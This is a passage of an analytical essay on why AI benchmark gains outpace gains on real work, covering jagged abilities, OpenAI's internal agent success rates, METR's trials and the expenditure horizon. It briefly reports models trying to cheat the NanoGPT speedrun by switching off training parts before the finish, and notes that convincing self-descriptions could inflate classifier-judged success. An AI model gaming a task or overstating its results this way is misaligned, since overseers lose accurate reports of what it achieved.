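Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and subtracts *σ*²/*q*, where *q* is the user's tolerance for error. A blind user, who can't see which answers are risky, should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*). A calibrated user, who sees the risk on each task, relies on the AI only when that risk is low enough. The table applies his formulas to three levels of tolerance.

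| Tolerance *q*, relative to the blind user's threshold | Value per task, blind user | Value per task, calibrated user |
|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 0 (doesn't use it) | 0.18 |
| At the threshold | 0 | 0.34 |
| Twice the threshold | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Knowing which tasks an AI does reliably is most useful while the AI can't yet be trusted on all of them, and adds little once it can.

In this model, more training adds pylons. Doubling their number cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. The average span the walker experiences is still 1.36 times the engineer's average. Absolute errors shrink while relative unevenness stays the same, which could explain why users keep running into surprising failures as scores rise. This result assumes that knowledge is scattered at random with the same density everywhere, and Gans acknowledges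 that real coverage varies.

Whether a real benchmark misleads in this way depends on how its makers choose questions. If they drew tasks at random from what users do, their average would match the walker's 6.8 meters. The average is biased when questions cluster around well-covered subjects, as they probably do in benchmarks that companies also use as training targets. Even an unbiased average would not show where the failures are, and the calibrated user's advantage comes entirely from knowing that.

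### One weak skill and a sudden gain

Gans's user does one task at a time, but a job often needs several skills together. Suppose an AI has four skills, with success rates of 90%, 90%, 90% and 30%, which average 75%. If a job needs all four parts to succeed, and they succeed or fail independently, the AI finishes it 22% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3). An AI with the same average but a 75% success rate on every skill finishes it 32% of the time.

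Improving the weak skill to 90% raises the average by 15 points, to 90%, and raises the job's success rate from 22% to 66%. Improving one of the strong skills from 90% to 100% would raise the job's success rate only to 24%. Someone who needs the whole job done would therefore barely notice improvement in the strong skills.

This can make steady progress on a benchmark average show up as a sudden jump in performance at work. In the next table, the average scores of two lines of models each rise by exactly 15 points a year. One line improves on its strong skills first and its weak skill last, while the other improves on all four together.

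| Year | Average, both lines | Skills of the uneven line | Job success, uneven line | Job success, even line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70, 70, 70, 30 | 10% | 13% |
| 2 | 75% | 90, 90, 90, 30 | 22% | 32% |
| 3 | 90% | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 66% | 66% |

The uneven line gains 12 points in the second year and 44 in the third, while the even line gains 19 and then 34. Part of the faster rise in the third year comes from multiplying four numbers, since the even line speeds up too. The rest comes from the weak skill catching up. Someone who saw only the job results might report a breakthrough in the third year, though the average rose no faster than before.

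Coey uses the same multiplication, which economists call O-ring production, to show that the jump can happen without a better model. If a person who is 85% reliable at each of the four skills takes over the AI's weak one, the pair succeeds 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the person alone and 22% for the AI alone. But someone has to split the job into parts and assign each to the right worker, and Coey points out that some jobs are too messy for that.

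Morris and colleagues extend the reasoning to employment. They conjecture that a highly jagged AI will mostly complement people, who keep the work it does badly. A smoother AI, they suggest, might have little effect until it becomes cheaper than people and then replace them quickly. The four-skill example fits this conjecture but rests on the same assumptions. If failures tend to coincide, because one hard case causes several skills to fail at once, the job could succeed as often as 30% of the time before the weak skill improves. A worker who catches mistakes partway through would raise the success rate further. Prunty and colleagues leave open how abilities combine on real tasks.

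### Proposed causes

The evidence that models are uneven is much better than the evidence about why they are. The three usual explanations are compatible with one another, and each has some support, but neither Morris and colleagues nor the theorists who followed them ran an experiment that changed a supposed cause and measured the result.

The most popular explanation is that companies train models most heavily on tasks with answers a computer can check. Morris and colleagues suggest that this training may make models' abilities more uneven, and that broader pre-training data may even them out. Recent progress has been concentrated in programming and mathematics, which fits this explanation, as does METR's November finding that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. But companies also have commercial reasons to improve coding, and would probably have put more data and effort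 into it even if computers couldn't check the answers.

Clock reading doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is about as verifiable as arithmetic. A short program can draw a clock face showing any time and check the answer. Checkable answers make intensive training possible, but a developer still has to decide that the task is worth the effort.

A second explanation is uneven training data. VentureBeat reports that when researchers trained models further on 5,000 artificial clock images, the models improved only on familiar formats and still failed on distorted dials and thinner hands. That fits the idea that models do well on inputs close to their training data. It also suggests that more of the same data wouldn't be enough. The researchers pointed to the models' difficulty in combining several visual cues, such as which hand is which and where each one points.

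Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, describe a related pattern they call ability inversion, in which models appear strong at advanced reasoning but struggle with counting and simple symbol manipulation. They cite work in which scores fell when researchers changed a task's rules, which would be expected if models rely on familiar examples. They also counted which abilities researchers study. Of 15,934 papers on language models, 22.3% dealt directly with the meaning of language and 21.3% with reasoning, while six of the 14 abilities on their list each appeared in fewer than 2%.

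If researchers neglect an ability, that could lead to its neglect in training, but the count covers papers, not training data. Planning also weakens the case for a link between research attention and performance, because it was the third most studied ability, at 13.5%, but still among the weakest in the profiles by Prunty and colleagues.

The newest explanation is that a model's abilities share a limited amount of training. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the model's parameters, each of which improves some abilities more than others. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) define an ability's share of the training as its portion of the total improvement at each step, and jaggedness as the variance of the gains over the whole run. Because the shares always add up to one, a larger share for coding leaves less for everything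 else, unless training on coding also helps the other abilities.

They offer a theorem that uneven training must produce uneven gains. They assume that the gain from a unit of training stays between a fixed minimum and maximum, but the theorem seems to need a stronger assumption. Suppose a unit of training improves skill A by 2 points and skill B by 1. A run that gives A one unit and B two raises both by 2 points, so uneven training produces equal gains. The theorem is guaranteed to hold only if every skill improves at about the same rate per unit of training, and there is little reason to expect that.

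Shu and Wei present their paper as theory and list five predictions that others could test. For example, they predict that imbalance early in training will forecast later jaggedness better than model size does, and that adding an explicit training goal for a neglected ability will make it improve faster. They also predict that making a model bigger without broadening its training goals will leave it uneven. Gans reaches a similar conclusion about scale from quite different assumptions, but agreement between two untested theories isn't much evidence. Shu and Wei acknowledge that their measurements would depend on how a tester divides a model's behavior into abilities, a choice with no single right answer.

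### Is the human yardstick the cause?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". They define a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people. One could object that the unevenness therefore lies in the comparison rather than in the model. A person who can read a clock at a glance but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head would look very jagged if calculators were the standard.

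The objection holds for statements that rank a model's abilities against one another. Calling a model better at mathematics than at reading clocks requires a common unit for the two tests, usually human performance. The eight-dimension study also relies on human performance, since Prunty and colleagues designed its scale so that most adults could meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand. They warn that the same level in two dimensions doesn't mean the same difficulty. If they had numbered every demand on object permanence three levels higher, the estimate for that dimension would have been about 3.3 instead of 0.3, and the profile would look much flatter.

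Renumbering a scale, however, moves every system together, so it can't create differences between systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.9 lead on planning would stay the same, as would the small differences on knowledge. Abilities therefore improve at different rates from one model to another, regardless of the human comparison. This is compatible with the general factor behind indices like the ECI, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) suggests may largely reflect model size. A bigger model can be better at everything and still improve much more at some things than at others.

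Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted benchmark scores. Researchers in these studies compare a model with itself on two versions of the same problem, so no human score is involved. Karpathy's example of 9.11 and 9.9, by contrast, is striking only to people who find the question easy.

The comparison with humans is also the relevant one for someone deciding which work to give an AI, because people judge a new task by how hard it would be for them. The consultants had no other way to judge, and on the business problem those with GPT-4 gave more wrong answers than those without it.

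## Performance on real work

Researchers prepared the two assignments in the consultant experiment, but at work people give an AI whatever they need done that day, often with missing background and no answer key. If benchmark scores rose only because of how people build tests, the improvement should be smaller or absent in records of such work.

The most detailed records come from AI companies, whose researchers use the companies' own models to develop the next ones.

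### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents finished tasks that the company's researchers gave them. A task counted as finished only if no person stepped in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.3 |

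The success rate at least doubled in seven months, even though nobody wrote these tasks as a test. But results from only two dates can't show whether the pace was changing during that time.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The next table covers 1 August to 18 October and combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

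| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Benchmark scores have risen fastest in programming, yet the programming rows are in the lower half of the table. An agent watching a training run mostly has to notice that something has gone wrong, while one writing serving code has to fit it into a large existing system, where a small mistake can break everything else. Agents may also look better at communication because a mediocre summary passes more easily than a program that doesn't run.

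One sign of progress doesn't depend on scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that researchers now ask for help less often in one of the company's main internal support channels. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

### How OpenAI judged success

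In September, OpenAI said it used an AI agent to classify each session as a success or a failure. It estimated how long a person would have needed and used that as a proxy for difficulty. It included only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and it dropped any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

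The September and November posts also measure different things, so their figures don't form a single trend. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person helped, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months involved at least one intervention.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate substantially. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 32 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 38, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 30. The reported rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

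A classifier can also start to mistake more failures for successes. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished sometimes needs substantial correction by a person. If the classifier passed 5% of failures in March and 15% in October because newer models describe their work more convincingly, the reported rise from 23% to 46% would correspond to a true rise from 19% to 36%, which is still large but about a quarter smaller.

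OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't measure the models' ability alone. The table by kind of work shows how much this could matter. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks, and monitoring's share of these tasks grew from 10% to 40%, the average success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents.

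The September post gives some reason to worry about this. From January to August, agents' output grew in every category of research work, notably in technical help and monitoring, the top two activities in the table. But OpenAI also saw researchers delegate longer and higher-level tasks, and harder tasks within a time band would lower its success rate, so the net effect could go either way. To remove this effect, OpenAI could give each kind of work the same weight in March and October, or give the October agents the March tasks.

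OpenAI makes, sells and scores the agents, which is a reason for caution even if its staff are careful. Anthropic's internal figures have a similar weakness. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but Claude supplied some of the ratings. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

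### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that data like these show AI performance on real work lagging far behind benchmark performance, and that the gap is growing. He estimates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after raising the reported success rate to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google, which published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, is about 9 minutes.

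He compares these with horizons predicted from benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and 6 hours for Google, 41 times its figure. He estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, was more than 100 times too high.

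METR's last regular measurement at 80% was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the 9-hour and 6-hour predictions are extrapolations, though only by a doubling or so. The gap from the measured 4 hours is 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google, although Mythos Preview is neither company's model.

The two sides also measure human time differently. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled programmer who is new to the problem. Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast, a difference METR knew about and the AI 2027 forecasters tried to allow for. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume people who know the code, and the full tenfold correction applies, the gaps shrink from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam is right that METR's hours shouldn't be read as hours of an OpenAI researcher's day. But, as METR argues in defense of its human times, a fixed conversion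 factor would not change the doubling time.

His claim about growth is therefore the more important one. He writes that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The Google figures can't be used to test this because they cover a single period. The OpenAI figures cover only four months, so even a horizon that doubled every four months would have doubled just once.

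### The picture at 50%

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a longer window. For each month, the calculation places the two success rates at the middle of their bands on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and draws the kind of line METR uses through them. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation assuming that one task in ten was impossible, for instance because the request made no sense, and measures success on the rest.

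| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, reported rates | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, reported rates | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, a tenth of tasks impossible | 1 h | 3 h | 4 months |
| 80% horizon, a tenth of tasks impossible | 15 min | 26 min | 9 months |

The 80% rows support Naam. The horizon hardly moved on the reported rates, and it still grew slowly after the correction. His 16-minute figure already includes a correction for impossible tasks, so its match with the unadjusted October figure is a coincidence.

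The rows for a 50% success rate, the rate used in METR's best-known chart, support his opponents. At that rate, the horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI doubled roughly every four or five months. That is nearly as fast as the benchmarks predicted, since the ECI's 14 points a year and Naam's rule of thumb imply a doubling about every four months.

The calculation uses only two points per month, and the 80% horizons are far below the shortest task in either band, so the slow growth at 80% is partly an extrapolation. Bad tasks also cap the success rate, as they would for a 99% horizon on METR's suite. If a fifth of the requests here were impossible, 80% would be out of reach. Naam says that allowing for this uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. The table supports him on the direction of the gap but not on its size, because assuming that one task in ten is bad halves the doubling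 time at 80%.

Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months, and Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close such gaps quickly. His argument depends on growth at the 80% success rate remaining slow. OpenAI's data cover too little time to show whether it will, and they can't rule out that changes in delegation produced some of the growth at 50%. As with METR's horizons, which success rate matters more depends on how easily someone can check the work.

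### The cost of a one percent improvement

Company records show how agents do on the tasks they happen to get, whereas a controlled test can fix the task and the budget. METR's expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. The budget covers human labor, computing power for experiments and the price of running the AI.

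METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

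Six models then worked alone from an already highly optimized version of the program, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress, as METR found that their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, $10,000 would have produced a 4% gain.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could go into the project, but called most of them parameter tweaks. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

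METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the horizon depends on it. If a model's gains stop at 1.5%, its horizon is what a 1.5% gain costs people, which is $3,750 at $2,500 per percent and $7,500 at $5,000. The comparison may also underrate the AI, because later improvements in such a contest probably cost people more than early ones. An average over the contest's whole history could therefore understate what a person would have spent from the same starting point. METR did not test any models from the summer of 2026 onward.

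OpenAI's records leave open whether unclear instructions explain why the models fell behind. The test still rules that out, because the goal was a single number that a computer could measure. The models found easy improvements and then ran out of them.

### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Mantell and Stewart describe how Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham, researchers at Epoch AI, tested whether models could do the researchers' jobs. Hong and Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of the institute's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no help.

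Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The strongest models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short when designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Astra had already solved 98% of FrontierMath's hardest tier by then, which makes the contrast striking. But each of the 11 tasks is worth 9 percentage points, and a single attempt can't distinguish a model that usually fails from one that was unlucky. "Reliably" is also a high bar, since a model with a 70% chance of meeting the standard on each task would have only a 2% chance of meeting it on all 11. And because Epoch AI ran the test only once, the result can't show whether the gap to the institute's standards is shrinking as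 fast as benchmark scores are rising.

### Programmers with and without AI

Most people use AI as a helper, so an agent's performance alone may be a poor measure of how much faster AI makes them. In 2025, METR measured this speedup in a randomized trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

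The models dated from early 2025, and the developers knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. With AI, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

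Both intervals include zero, and METR had little confidence in the estimates. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the trial likely understated the gain. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster points to real improvement, but the intervals are too wide to estimate its rate.

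METR's 2025 result is also a reason to give surveys less weight. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers show how much the staff value the tools, but METR's developers were also sure that AI was helping when they were actually working more slowly with it.

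### More code, slightly more software

Gains on individual tasks do not always lead to equal gains in finished products. In a 2026 study, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

The difference may arise because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and testing, design and decisions take as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was, and releases rise by 30%. Even if coding then became instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56% in total.

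Other explanations also fit the same two numbers. AI may write three lines of code where a person would write one, or developers may start many more projects that they never release. Some of the extra work might show up in later releases. Because 180% is the largest effect the study found, the typical gap is probably smaller.

OpenAI's records show a similar contrast between activity and results. Agents' running time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. But the two figures come from different versions of the index, and researchers adopted agents most heavily in the last few months, so most of the agents' effect on finished models may still be to come.

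Spending on agents is also a poor measure of what they produce. The median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says that a move to more expensive models, or a change in how models behave, can raise this figure without any extra work getting done.

Benchmark gains only weakly predict where people use better models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* studied 19 kinds of business department, such as engineering and marketing. It compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on each department's tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, with how fast the department's share of requests to frontier models grew. The correlation was 0.34, so the benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation. With only 19 departments, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes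 zero. Requests also measure demand, and a department can send more of them without finishing more work.

### Why benchmark gains shrink at work

Someone who hands a task to an agent has to check the result and do the task themselves if the agent failed. If the task takes a person *T* hours, writing instructions and checking take *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected saving is *pT* − *c* hours. Delegation saves time on average only when *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. The table shows the effect on a three-hour task, assuming the person catches every failure.

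| Agent's success rate | 23% | 46% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 30 minutes | Saves 11 min | Saves 53 min | Saves 1 h 54 min |
| Checking takes 90 minutes | Loses 49 min | Loses 7 min | Saves 54 min |

When checks are quick, OpenAI's improvement from a 23% to a 46% success rate makes the saving nearly five times as large. When checks are slow, the same improvement only reduces a loss, and a manager who looked at output would see no benefit from AI until the success rate passed 50%. So steady progress in the models can produce no visible gain at work for a long time and then a sudden one, much as a weak skill can hold back a whole job until it improves.

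It can take time to tell whether work is right. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day.

Unclear goals are a separate problem. Benchmark tasks are well defined, but Lee points out that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI's test fits this explanation, because models did worst on open-ended research. OpenAI's breakdown fits it less well, because agents succeeded at only 25% of serving tasks, where the code either works or doesn't, but at 69% of communication tasks, which have no single right answer. The expenditure horizon is further evidence that unclear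 goals aren't the whole explanation.

Bottlenecks lie outside the task. OpenAI expects the work agents can't do to take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit progress, and says computing power may also limit it. Its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record can't be credited to agents alone. Infobae reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no sign of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR added that its view had changed several times during the project and that it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

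The existing data can separate some of these explanations. METR's 2025 trial timed individual tasks, so the slowdown it found must have come from prompting, waiting and checking within the task rather than from a company's later approval steps. Demirer and colleagues found a loss between writing code and releasing it, but their two figures don't show whether slow review or wasted code caused it. OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than its 50% horizon, as we would expect if reliability were the main obstacle, but impossible requests would also produce some of this pattern. We can't tell from any of the company records whether gains came from better models or from better choices about what to delegate.

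According to The Decoder, METR says a controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organize. One difficulty, which METR encountered in its own follow-up trial, is that fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.
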